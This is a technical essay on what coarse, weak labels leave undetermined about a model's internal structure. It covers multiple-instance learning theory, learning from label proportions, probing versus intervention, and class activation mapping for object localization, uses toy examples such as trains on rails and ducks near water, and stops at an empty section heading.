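# What Training Objectives Leave Open About Internal Structure: Evidence from Weak Supervision

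## Coarse labels and the structure inside a model

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that do well on a measurable quantity called the training objective. For an image classifier, the objective is usually a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct labels. For a system that solves mathematics problems, it may be a reward for correct final answers. Both objectives measure outputs, and quite different internal computations can produce the same outputs, so a good score does not show how a model arrives at its answers.

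Weak supervision lets researchers measure part of that uncertainty. The term covers training with labels that are less detailed than the task the model is meant to learn. A hospital may know which tissue slides contain cancer without having outlines of the tumours, and a photo collection may be tagged "train" with no record of where the trains are. A model that gets only the tag may or may not learn to find the train. Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, calls this inexact supervision and distinguishes it from incomplete supervision, where some examples have no label, and inaccurate supervision, where some labels are wrong.

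### Bags, instances and the standard rule

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez named the multiple-instance problem in 1997 in *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles*, where they wanted to predict whether a molecule smells of musk. A drug or scent molecule works by fitting into a cavity on a much larger molecule. Small molecules can take on many shapes by rotating their internal bonds, and often only one of these shapes fits. Human judges can report that a molecule smells of musk, but not which shape was responsible. The paper compares this to a locksmith who has to work out what kind of key opens a supply room, when the staff will hand over only whole key chains and the locksmith may not try the door.

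Formally, let a molecule m have shapes m₁, m₂ and so on, and let g be a function that gives 1 for a shape that fits and 0 for one that does not. The observed result f is then

f(m) = 1 if g(mⱼ) = 1 for at least one j, and f(m) = 0 otherwise.

In the same year, Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated this rule in the terms that are now standard. The labelled whole is a bag, its unlabelled parts are instances, and a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is. They also applied the rule to images, learning a simple description of a person from images that contained that person. Learning from labelled bags is now called multiple-instance learning (MIL).

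Dietterich and colleagues wanted to approximate g, the inner function, but their labels were values of f. They counted a candidate for g as consistent with the data if it rejects every instance in every negative bag and accepts at least one instance in every positive bag. The requirement for positive bags is loose, because a candidate that accepts the wrong shape of a musk molecule is still consistent as long as the same kind of shape never appears in a non-musk molecule.

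The standard rule does not suit every problem. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of beach photos, which need both sand and water, and traffic jams, which need many cars. It also points out that accuracy on bags can differ widely from accuracy on instances. A model that wrongly accepts 1% of the instances in each negative bag is 99% accurate on negative instances but gets every negative bag wrong. In a positive bag, by contrast, once the model has accepted one true positive, its mistakes on the remaining instances don't affect whether it classifies the bag correctly.

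*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) fits photos into the scheme by treating an image as a bag of overlapping patches. A model of this sort has a patch scorer and a pooling rule, which combines the patches' scores (or their features) into one prediction for the image. Taking the maximum corresponds to the standard rule. Class activation mapping (CAM), a widely used method for getting object positions from a classifier, takes the average instead. The patch scores before averaging form a localization map, and a threshold turns the map into an outline of the object. The readout is the procedure that turns internal activity into a fine-grained answer, here the map and its threshold.

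### Trains and rails

A very small example shows what image labels can leave open. It has four photos, each made up of three patches. Every photo of a train also shows rails, and no other photo shows rails.

| Photo | Patches | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | train, rails, sky | train |
| 2 | train, rails, trees | train |
| 3 | road, trees, sky | no train |
| 4 | house, road, sky | no train |

Two patch scorers can fit the four photos' labels equally well. The train scorer gives 0.9 to a patch of train and 0.1 to anything else, and the rail scorer gives 0.9 to a patch of rails and 0.1 to anything else. With maximum pooling, both assign the photos a probability of "train" of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so both get all four labels right. The usual loss for a photo is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its correct label, which is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, for every photo and both scorers.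 Average pooling would not distinguish them either. In photo 1 the train scorer yields 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and the rail scorer yields 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, and any pooling rule that ignores the order of the patches returns the same result for both.

The train scorer labels all twelve individual patches correctly. The rail scorer labels eight correctly, but it is useless for finding trains because it misses both of them and marks two patches of rail as trains.

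If we add a fifth photo, with rails, trees and sky and the label "no train", the train scorer gives it 0.1 and has the same loss as before, 0.105. The rail scorer gives it 0.9, so the correct label gets a probability of only 0.1 and the loss on that photo is about 2.303. Averaged over five photos, the train scorer's loss stays at 0.105 and the rail scorer's rises to 0.545. Training that reaches the lowest loss will no longer end with the rail scorer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that uses the same example, calls such a picture a hard negative, meaning a picture without a train that a model relying on rails gets wrong.

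### What it means for an objective to determine a property

The example suggests a definition. With the training data, the kind of model and the loss fixed, some models come within a small margin of the lowest possible loss. The objective determines a property if all of these models have it, and leaves the property open if only some do.

If scorers can give only 0.9 or 0.1 to each kind of patch, exactly three reach the lowest loss on the first four photos under maximum pooling. One responds to trains, one to rails, and one to both. Sky, trees, road and house are ruled out because they all occur in negative photos. The first four photos therefore don't determine whether the model finds trains. Adding the fifth photo does, because only the train scorer then reaches the lowest loss.

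In a set of 1,000 photos with only one of empty rails, the rail scorer's average loss would be only about 0.002 higher than the train scorer's, and few people would call a model with that gap badly trained. Real patches also vary in ways the table doesn't show. For example, a scorer could respond to rails only where a train casts its shadow on them, and the fifth photo would not rule that out.

The definition adapts an idea from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to expose particular weaknesses. In every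 application they tried, from medical imaging to language, models with similar held-out scores performed differently on these tests. They were concerned with how models behave in new conditions. The definition here also covers properties of a model's internal computation, which can differ even between two models that give the same output for every input.

Real classifiers rarely resemble the pure rail scorer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Railroad is not a Train*, measured how much CAM confuses objects with their backgrounds, using pixel-level labels that image-level training does not use. For every 100 train pixels that CAM marked correctly, it marked 11 railroad pixels as train. The corresponding figure for water marked as boat was 74. The train maps were still mediocre, with an intersection-over-union (the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they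 cover) of 52.9%.

The fifth photo also has a counterpart in practice. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022) collected pictures that contain none of the 20 object classes in the standard Pascal VOC benchmark but that a classifier mistakes for one of them, such as rails without a train. If trains always come with rails, they ask, "how can one learn that rail is not part of the train?" Adding one such picture per class to 10,582 training images raised the average quality of the maps from 49.8% to 51.8%, though results varied considerably between runs. Trains were among the classes that gained most, along with airplanes, boats, birds and horses, all of which usually appear against a particular kind of background.

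Those gains needed more than the extra labels. When the researchers only labelled the new pictures as negatives, in a larger set of 5,190, average quality rose from 49.5% to 50.0%. It reached 53.3% only when they added a term to the loss that pushes the features of object photos away from those of the misleading ones. These figures average over many classes, which dilutes any change for trains. Still, a counterexample that rules out a solution in principle, as in the five-photo example, may change a large network only slightly.

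### Three claims about what is inside

Someone who says that a classifier "knows where the train is" may mean any of three things:

- The information can be decoded from the features: some procedure applied to the model's internal activity recovers the train's position.
- The model computes the instance-level answer on the way to its output: a train score for each patch exists inside it and feeds into the label.
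- The output depends on that computation: change the patch's train score and the label changes with it.

Extending the five-photo example shows how these differ. Suppose the model's features for each patch include two numbers, t for how train-like it is and r for how rail-like. A model that scores patches by r alone still has t among its features, so the trains' positions can be decoded even though t doesn't affect the label. A model that scores patches by the larger of t and r computes a train score on the way to its output, but if the train in photo 1 is painted over, the rails keep the prediction at 0.9. The label for that photo depends on the train only in a third model, which scores patches by t alone.

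The usual tool for the first claim is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. A probe can succeed even when the property is useless for the task the model was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the trained model's features with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of text in mixed tenses.

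Much of that information came from word vectors that the models had inherited from earlier training. With randomly initialized word vectors and the full training set, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%. This matters for image models because most weakly supervised ones also start from a pretrained network, so a property decoded from them may have little to do with the coarse labels.

Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, found that the first claim seems to hold without the second in image classifiers. The score maps for "train" covered both trains and tracks, but in the network's middle layers the two formed separate clusters of features. A person looked at the clusters for each of 1,000 classes and marked those that showed something other than the object, which took under six hours. Discarding the marked clusters, without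 retraining the network, improved localization by 4.9% on average in the 182 classes that had one, and raised it from 42% to 80% for speedboats. The distinction was already in the features, and the person added the information missing from the image labels about which cluster was the object.

Features can also affect the output when a probe can recover little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate vector for each image patch and updates it layer by layer, to count black shapes in synthetic images. In the last layers, a probe could recover the total count from the vector of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement changed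 the answer. The experiment used one small model and very artificial images. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar gap in a single language model. The expertise of a conversation partner was easiest to decode at layer 8, where altering it had no effect, and began to influence the output only near layer 36.

Replacing a vector and painting over a train are both interventions. An intervention changes part of the input or an internal activation to test whether the output depends on it. Only interventions can provide evidence for the third claim.

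### Why weak supervision is a good test bed

Most claims about the inside of a neural network can't be checked against a known correct answer. If someone proposes that a language model represents its reader's expertise, nobody can look up what the correct internal representation would have been. With weak supervision, the correct answers often exist but aren't used in training. Pascal VOC, for example, includes pixel-level outlines of its objects. Researchers can train a model on the class labels alone, which don't include the objects' locations, and then compare its localization maps with the outlines. Two models that classify whole images equally accurately can differ greatly in how well their maps match the outlines.

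Such keys are not always available. Carbonneau and colleagues note that few MIL benchmarks have labels for single instances, and Dietterich and colleagues had to build an artificial data set to have one with known answers. The keys that exist can also be inaccurate. In Pascal VOC, the outlines for "dining table" often include the plates and food, so a model that correctly leaves out the plates scores lower. This may be why results for that class got worse when Lee and colleagues added their misleading pictures. Choe and colleagues found another problem: developers of localization methods had routinely tuned thresholds and other settings on images with known object positions, sometimes on the test set itself, so part of the apparent success came from labels that were supposed to be absent.

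Even a clean comparison with the outlines provides evidence mainly about the first two claims. A map that matches the outlines shows that a readout can extract the train's position from the network. Testing whether the label depends on the train still requires painting over the train in the image and running the classifier again.

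## What a label on the whole determines about the parts

In the train example, one photo of empty rails determined whether the labels were enough to separate trains from rails. Learning theorists study more generally when bag labels carry enough information to recover instance labels, whatever model is trained on them. This depends mainly on which instances occur together, so collecting more bags of the same kind often doesn't help.

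### Instances that occur independently

The easiest case is when the instances in every bag are drawn independently from the same distribution. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that learning from such bags reduces to learning from single examples with one-sided label noise, where some negative examples are mislabeled as positive but all positive examples are labeled correctly.

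To see how this works, take one instance at random from each bag and give it the bag's label. Let bags contain 10 instances, and let 10% of all instances be positive. A positive instance always gets a positive label, because its presence makes the bag positive. A negative instance gets a positive label only if at least one of the other nine instances is positive, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61.

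Because the draws are independent, every kind of negative patch, whether it shows sky, trees or rails, carries a positive label about 61% of the time. Positive kinds carry one 100% of the time, so a learner can separate the two by counting how often each kind is labeled positive and setting a threshold at 80%. This doesn't take much data, since the chance that a negative kind gets ten positive labels in a row is only 0.7%.

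Real patches rarely repeat exactly, so a learner has to generalize from one patch to similar ones. Blum and Kalai's result covers this too. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from examples with one-sided noise can also be learned efficiently from independent bags. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, point out that this includes every class known to be efficiently learnable without noise.

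Larger bags make yes-or-no labels less useful, and a label on a large bag is informative only when positive instances are rare. If 10% of instances are positive and bags hold 50 of them, a negative instance lands in a negative bag only 0.6% of the time. With bags of 100, the figure is 0.003%, and nearly every bag is positive. If only 1% of instances are positive, the figure for bags of 100 is 37%.

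A similar result holds when labels are numbers. *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) studies bags whose label equals the label of one unknown instance. It proves that for randomly drawn bags, a model with low error on the bags very probably has low error on the instances. But there may be no practical way to find such a model, even when the labels contain the information needed. The paper shows that even when each bag has only two instances and a linear model fits perfectly, getting the loss below a certain fixed constant is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

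### Ducks, feet and water

Patches in a photo aren't independent, since rails tend to appear where trains do. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) asked what labels can still determine despite this dependence, under assumptions generous to the learner. Each patch shows one recognizable cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky, and each cue belongs either to the object or to the background. The learner is also given the exact probability that a photo is labelled "duck" given any one cue, as if it had unlimited data. It uses this probability, p(duck | cue), as the patch's score and marks every patch that scores above a threshold as duck. Many localization methods, including CAM, do approximately this.

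Their lemma is that some threshold marks exactly the object if and only if, for every object cue and every background cue,

p(duck | object cue) / p(duck | background cue) ≥ 1.

The reason is simple. A threshold that accepts all of the object and none of the background has to fit between the lowest-scoring object cue and the highest-scoring background cue. (The lemma allows a ratio of exactly 1 because it assumes that scores vary continuously, so that exact ties have probability zero. With a short list of cues, the object cues have to score strictly higher.)

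Here is their duck case with invented numbers, for a collection in which half of the photos show ducks:

| Cue | Patches per 1,000 in duck photos | Patches per 1,000 in other photos | p(duck \| cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| head | 40 | 1 | 0.98 |
| water | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| feet | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| sky | 200 | 300 | 0.40 |

Feet and water have the same ratio, 0.67/0.86, or about 0.78, so no threshold separates them. At a threshold of 0.9, the map covers only the head. At 0.6, it includes the feet but also the water. It then marks 360 of every 1,000 patches in duck photos, and 300 of those are water.

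This reversal can't happen under the standard MIL rule. If a patch of duck's foot is a positive instance, any photo that contains one is a duck photo, so no other photo contains one. Feet then score 20/(20 + 0) = 1, and they would score 1 even if they were ten times rarer. Choe and colleagues explain their case by the fact that duck photos contain more water than feet, but the reversal also requires feet to appear in photos without the label "duck".

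A photo labeled as having no duck can still contain patches that look like part of one. Annotators overlook ducks, and even when the label is correct, a small patch of a goose's foot may look just like a duck's. The problem is worse when the classes are similar. In CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species, a patch of plain brown feathers from one bird could also appear in photos of many other species. Choe and colleagues suspect that models trained on CUB concentrate on parts of the bird because every photo contains a bird, and they suggest adding photos without birds.

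Where the standard rule does hold for patches, every object cue scores 1, so the method can fail only through a tie, when some background cue also scores 1 because it never occurs in a negative photo. Rails were such a cue in the first four photos of the train example. In a tie, the labels fit both cues equally well, and an inductive bias may happen to pick the right one. In a reversal, estimating the label probabilities more accurately makes a model more certain to score water above feet.

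Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can localize correctly when a background cue predicts the label better than part of the object does. Their lemma supports a narrower claim, because it covers only methods that threshold the label's probability given a patch. A method could also use the fact that feet are attached to a duck's body, or features from a network trained differently, but that information would have to come from somewhere other than the image labels.

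### Learning to label bags

A well-known positive result about MIL may seem to conflict with this. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) proved that the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with bag size when rules give yes-or-no answers, and as a power of the logarithm in more general settings. Their result holds even if the instances in a bag depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

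The proof uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and the amount of data needed for learning grows roughly in proportion to it. Diochnos and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Let the instance rules have VC dimension d, and suppose that they can produce every possible labelling of s bags, each with r instances. There are 2ˢ such labellings. The bags contain at most rs instances, and by a classical result the rules can label that many instances in at most (ers/d)ᵈ ways, where e is about 2.718. Since the instance labels fix the bag labels, it follows that

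2ˢ ≤ (ers/d)ᵈ.

The left side doubles with every additional bag and soon exceeds the right side, which limits s. For bags of 10, s can be at most about 7.7 times d, and for bags of 1,000, about 15.3 times d, so making bags a hundred times larger only roughly doubles the limit. Diochnos and colleagues also showed that the logarithmic growth occurs for halfspaces (rules that split the feature space with a flat boundary), so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor.

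This proof uses instance labels only to derive bag labels, so it treats two instance rules as the same if they label every bag identically. The theorem guarantees accuracy only on new bags. Where rails always appear with trains, a learner can return the rail scorer and still meet that guarantee. Sabato and Tishby state this limit and give a simpler example. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, then all bags are positive, and their labels can't be used to distinguish positive instances from negative ones.

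Later work on faster algorithms also gives guarantees only for bags. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) gives efficient methods for labelling future bags, even when the instances within a bag have different distributions. When a bag's label is an average, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on bag size.

### Conditions for learning instance labels

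Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, showed that instance labels can be learned under two conditions much weaker than independence. The first is the standard rule that positive instances never occur in negative bags. The second is that every negative instance sometimes occurs in a negative bag. More exactly, for some fixed γ > 0, a bag containing any given negative instance is negative with probability at least γ.

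Their example of what goes wrong without the second condition is a set of photos for learning "spoon" where every spoon lies next to a fork and no fork appears without a spoon. A fork then has zero probability of being in a negative bag. With independent draws, the condition holds automatically. In that case, γ is the probability that all the other instances in the bag are negative, which was 0.9⁹, or 0.39, in the example with bags of 10. Unlike Blum and Kalai's setting, this one lets the probability vary from instance to instance, so sky may be common in negative photos and rails rare.

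Under these conditions, Doran and Ray proved that a learner can get the error on instances below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples on the order of

(1/εγ) · (d · log(1/εγ) + log(1/δ)).

Here an example is a single instance with its bag's label, and d is again the VC dimension. The guarantee requires more examples when γ is small. In a collection where 500 photos show trains on rails and one shows empty rails, γ is at most about 0.002, so the guarantee requires roughly 200 times as many examples as with a γ of 0.39.

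The proof relies on a learning strategy that picks a rule that rejects every instance from the negative bags and accepts as many instances from the positive bags as possible. On the first four train photos, it would choose the scorer that accepts both trains and rails, since no negative photo contains either. With the photo of empty rails added, it would choose the scorer that accepts only trains. Most MIL methods instead fit an instance rule by minimizing error on bags, and Doran and Ray caution that it isn't clear whether a rule found this way labels instances correctly.

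The opposite inference, from instances to bags, is safer. Doran and Ray showed that if no bag has more than m instances, a rule that mislabels a fraction ε of instances mislabels at most a fraction mε of bags. For bags of 10, a 1% error rate on instances means an error rate of at most 10% on bags.

Auer and colleagues had earlier shown that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can learn even box-shaped rules for instances from arbitrary bags. Doran and Ray point out that the proof depends on negative instances that occur only in positive bags, which their second condition excludes.

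Ranking instances is easier than labelling them. Positive instances occur in positive bags with probability 1 and negative ones with probability at most 1 − γ, so any model that estimates this probability closely enough will rank positive instances above negative ones. Labelling them also requires a threshold, such as 1 − γ/2, halfway between 1 and 1 − γ, and bag labels don't directly reveal γ. This is one reason tuning a localization threshold on images with known object positions adds information.

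Doran and Ray tested the ranking claim on 45 data sets of images, text and birdsong that had instance labels to check against. They trained a standard classifier on single instances, each with its bag's label, and compared it with four MIL versions of the same type of classifier. The standard classifier had the best average rank of the five. They take this as evidence that negative instances occur in negative bags in many real problems, although they didn't measure γ. The standard classifier still failed on some data sets. On one text data set, it ranked a random positive instance above a random negative one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while two of the MIL methods did so 94% of the time.

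### Adding counterexamples

When the labels leave a tie or a reversal, the most direct remedy is to collect negative bags that contain the misleading cue, as Choe and colleagues recommend. In the duck table, water scores lower than feet once 300/(300 + w) falls below 0.67, where w is the number of water patches per 1,000 in the other photos. That requires increasing w from 50 to more than 150, for example by adding photos of lakes without ducks. At 200, water scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.65 marks only the head and feet.

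They also suggest collecting positive photos that show more of the neglected object cue. In the table, feet would have to rise from 20 to more than 60 patches per 1,000 in duck photos to overtake water.

When several scorers fit the labels equally well, more varied positive photos are less useful than negative ones for telling them apart. Adding a photo of a train with no rails in view to the first four train photos would rule out the rail scorer. The scorer that responds to both trains and rails would still get every label right while marking rails as train. Only a negative photo with rails rules out both.

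Photos that break a misleading correlation are scarce. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, if they occurred naturally in large numbers, they would already be in the training data and there would be no misleading correlation to remove. Someone has to look for them, and when none exist, it may be possible to make them. To stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, label the patches of a few hundred images as foreground or background and train a second network to separate the two in all the others. They then fill in the holes in the backgrounds and paste in different foregrounds. The method works well even if no original image breaks the correlation. The image labels don't specify which patches are foreground, so this information comes from the patch labels on those few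 hundred images.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) proposes a way to keep classifiers from confusing industrial smoke with the chimneys it comes from. The method needs no extra supervision or prior knowledge. If the labels fit smoke and chimneys equally well, any improvement must come from the method's inductive bias, which is a preference for solutions on which different network architectures agree. The labels can't guarantee that this preference favours smoke over chimneys, because that depends on the images and the networks.

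### Proportions in place of yes or no

A bag label can also contain more detail, as in learning from label proportions, where it gives the fraction of the bag that is positive. Election results by district are one example. Apple's and Google's advertising systems also now report purchases only as totals for groups of users, while advertisers want to predict what individuals will do.

For the four train photos, the proportions would be 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. They rule out the scorer that accepts both trains and rails, because it would give 2/3 for the first two photos. The train scorer and the rail scorer both still fit, since each accepts one patch in three in those photos. A photo in which a train fills two patches and rails fill one would distinguish them. Proportions can distinguish an object from a distractor only if the amounts of the two vary separately.

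*On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) describes the worst case, in which every bag is exactly half positive and a model that gives every instance the wrong label still predicts every proportion perfectly. The paper also proves a guarantee for nearly pure bags. If at least a fraction 1 − η of a bag's instances have the same label, and the predicted proportion is off by at most ε, the model labels at least a fraction 1 − 2η − ε of the bag's instances correctly.

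That guarantee can hold even when a model misses all the tumour on a slide. Suppose 5 of a slide's 100 patches show tumour. A model that marks 5 healthy patches instead predicts the right proportion and labels 90% of the patches correctly, which is exactly the accuracy the formula guarantees.

When bags are drawn at random, label proportions are very informative. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many instances a learner needs, in bags of k, to come within β of the best achievable squared error on single instances. If the class of models contains the ideal predictor, the learner needs about k/β instances, compared with k³/β for an earlier method, and the paper proves that the dependence on k can't be improved. Since each bag holds k instances, that is about 1/β bags. Apart from logarithmic factors,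 then, the number of bags needed doesn't grow with their size, and one proportion is about as informative as one instance label. By contrast, if 10% of instances are positive, a label recording only whether a bag of 100 contains any positives would be "yes" for all but about 3 bags in 100,000.

A model can have a bag-level loss close to zero without having learned anything about the instances. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives the example of instance labels spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that always predicts 1/2 regardless of its input. Its average squared error on single instances is 1/12, or about 0.083. On the averages of bags of k instances, the errors above and below 1/2 mostly cancel, so the average squared error is only 1/(12k), or about 0.0008 for bags of 100.

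### A few annotations per class

The easiest remedy is to ask a person which cue is the object, as Kolesnikov and Lampert did with their clusters of features. Each class had only two to four clusters, and the person judged them from heatmaps on about a dozen training images, which took a few seconds per class.

The gains averaged 4.9% in the classes with a distractor and were concentrated where one would expect. Snowmobiles, which nearly always appear on snow, rose from 32% to 60%. In Pascal VOC, only two of the 20 classes, boats and trains, had serious distractors. When Kolesnikov and Lampert retrained a segmentation model on the corrected maps, its intersection-over-union on the test images rose by 14.2 points for boats and 18.9 for trains. The average over all classes rose only from 51.5% to 53.2%, because the other classes barely changed.

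An ordinary image label is one among thousands or millions, so it has little influence on the final model. An answer about a cluster applies to every image of the class, however large the training set is. How cleanly a class's features split into clusters can also help predict whether the class needs an answer. When Kolesnikov and Lampert sorted the classes by this measure, annotating the first 15% gave half of the total improvement.

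Results got worse for a few classes. A box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough for the benchmark to count the towel as found. Removing the person from the map eliminates these accidental successes. A more basic limit is that the network's features must already separate the object from the distractor. If trains and rails fell into the same cluster, labeling clusters could not separate them, and someone would have to label patches or photograph empty rails.

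## How image classifiers come to locate objects, and how well

Networks trained only on image labels often locate objects fairly well, even though the labels may not determine where the objects are. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM). Most later work on weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), the task of locating objects with a model trained only on image labels, builds on CAM.

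### From one score to a score per position

CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a photo in many layers. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid, often 14 by 14 cells, and the number in each cell shows how strongly a learned pattern appears around that position. The network averages each map over all its cells (global average pooling). The score for a class is a weighted sum of these averages, with one learned weight per map.

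Let fₖ(i) be the value of map k in cell i, wₖ the weight of map k for the class "duck", and N the number of cells. The duck score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the score is also

S = (1/N) Σᵢ M(i), where M(i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i).

M is the class activation map. It contains a duck score for every cell, and the network uses the average of these scores to label the photo.

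In an invented example with a three-by-three grid, a duck's head is in the top right cell and its body fills the middle row. One feature map responds to duck heads and has weight 4, and another responds to feathers and has weight 1.

| | Head map | Feather map | Duck map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 13 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

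The head map averages 4/9 and the feather map 6/9, so the score is 4 × 4/9 + 1 × 6/9 = 22/9, or about 2.44. The cells of the duck map add up to 22, so their average is also 22/9.

To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the highest value and drew a box around the largest connected group. In the example, the cutoff is 2.6, which keeps only the cells with values 13 and 6. The correct box covers the six cells in the top two rows, so the intersection-over-union is 2/6, or 0.33, below the minimum of 0.5 that benchmarks usually require. With a cutoff of 10%, the box grows to four cells and passes with 0.67, although the network and its map are the same.

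The values in a CAM map are part of the model's own computation, unlike a probe's output. If one cell of the duck map rises by 9, the duck score rises by 1. But the positions are less exact than the grid makes them look, because each cell in the last layer depends on a wide area of the photo, so a high value may come partly from pixels outside the cell.

### Why the maps favour telling parts

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to such a map. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to any cell of that class's map is

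∂L/∂M(i) = −(1 − p)/N.

This is the same for the duck's head, its body and the water. The loss depends on the duck map only through its average, so a map with 5.5 in each of the four duck cells would have the same loss as the one in the table, and it would outline the duck perfectly. A map with 22 in a single cell of water would have the same loss too.

The preference for heads comes from photos of other classes. Let Fₖ be the average of feature map k in a photo, wₖ the weight of that map in the duck score, and p the probability the network gives to "duck". For a duck photo, the derivative of the loss with respect to wₖ is −(1 − p)Fₖ, so training raises the weights of the patterns that appear in it. For a photo of something else, the derivative is pFₖ, so training lowers the weights of the patterns in that photo. Feathers also appear in photos of geese and swans, so the increases and decreases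 largely cancel. A duck's head appears almost only in duck photos, so its weight keeps rising.

The factor 1 − p also explains why training may stop before the map covers the body. The factor falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when the head alone has brought p to 0.99, which makes the pressure to use anything else fifty times weaker.

With maximum pooling, the score is the highest value in the map, and only that cell receives a gradient. The map in the table would score 13 and the perfect outline only 5.5, so the loss is lower for the map with the peak. Zhou and colleagues argued that average pooling encourages a network to find an object's full extent, because every part it recognizes adds to the score. Recognizing more parts does raise the score, but a stronger response to the head raises it just as much.

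### First results

Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015) used maximum pooling in *Is object localization for free?*. Their network scores a window of 224 by 224 pixels at many positions in a photo and keeps the highest score for each class. Training raises the motorbike score of the best window, and of others that look like it, if the photo contains a motorbike, and lowers it otherwise. The early layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos, and stayed fixed, so only the last layers learned from the new labels.

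Oquab and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guarantees the highest-scoring window is on the object. They expected wrong windows to do little harm because the errors should vary across the dataset. Rails under trains are an exception because the same error recurs across many photos. The trained network predicted the approximate positions of objects but not their extents, which is consistent with the gradient reaching only one window per photo.

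Zhou and colleagues compared the two pooling rules in otherwise identical networks trained on ImageNet. A prediction counted as correct if one of the network's five most likely classes was right and its box was too. The localization error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling. Classification error was also slightly lower with average pooling, at 13.2% compared with 13.9%, so a small part of the difference may come from better labelling.

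The same experiments gave an early sign that better classification does not guarantee better localization. The original version of this network, GoogLeNet, has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. Its classification error of 11.3% was lower than that of the version with 14 by 14 cells, but its localization error was higher, at 49.3%.

On ImageNet's test photos, Zhou and colleagues reached a localization error of 37.1% without training on boxes. This was close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, but well above the 26.7% of GoogLeNet trained with boxes. The 37.1% also depended partly on box labels. The error was 42.9% until Zhou and colleagues adopted a rule that proposes several boxes of different sizes, which they kept because it improved results on validation photos with known object locations.

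### Attempts to spread the map

Later methods mostly tried to make the map cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random squares of each training photo so the network can't always rely on the head. ACoL gives the network two classifiers and erases the region that scores highest in the first from the features passed to the second. ADL also removes high-scoring regions, but only in some training steps and without a second classifier. SPG provisionally labels the network's highest-scoring regions as object and its lowest-scoring regions as background, and uses these labels for additional training. CutMix pastes a piece of one photo into another and mixes their labels accordingly.

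In the grid example, erasing the top right cell lowers the duck score from 2.44 to 1. This raises the loss, so training increases the weight of feathers more strongly. But if a method erases all four cells of the duck, only water is left to explain the label, and training will increase the weight of water instead. Avoiding this requires information about the object's size, which image labels don't contain.

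The published results looked like steady progress. On CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species, the share of photos where the method got both the species and the box right rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with ADL. The equivalent share on ImageNet rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

### A comparison on equal terms

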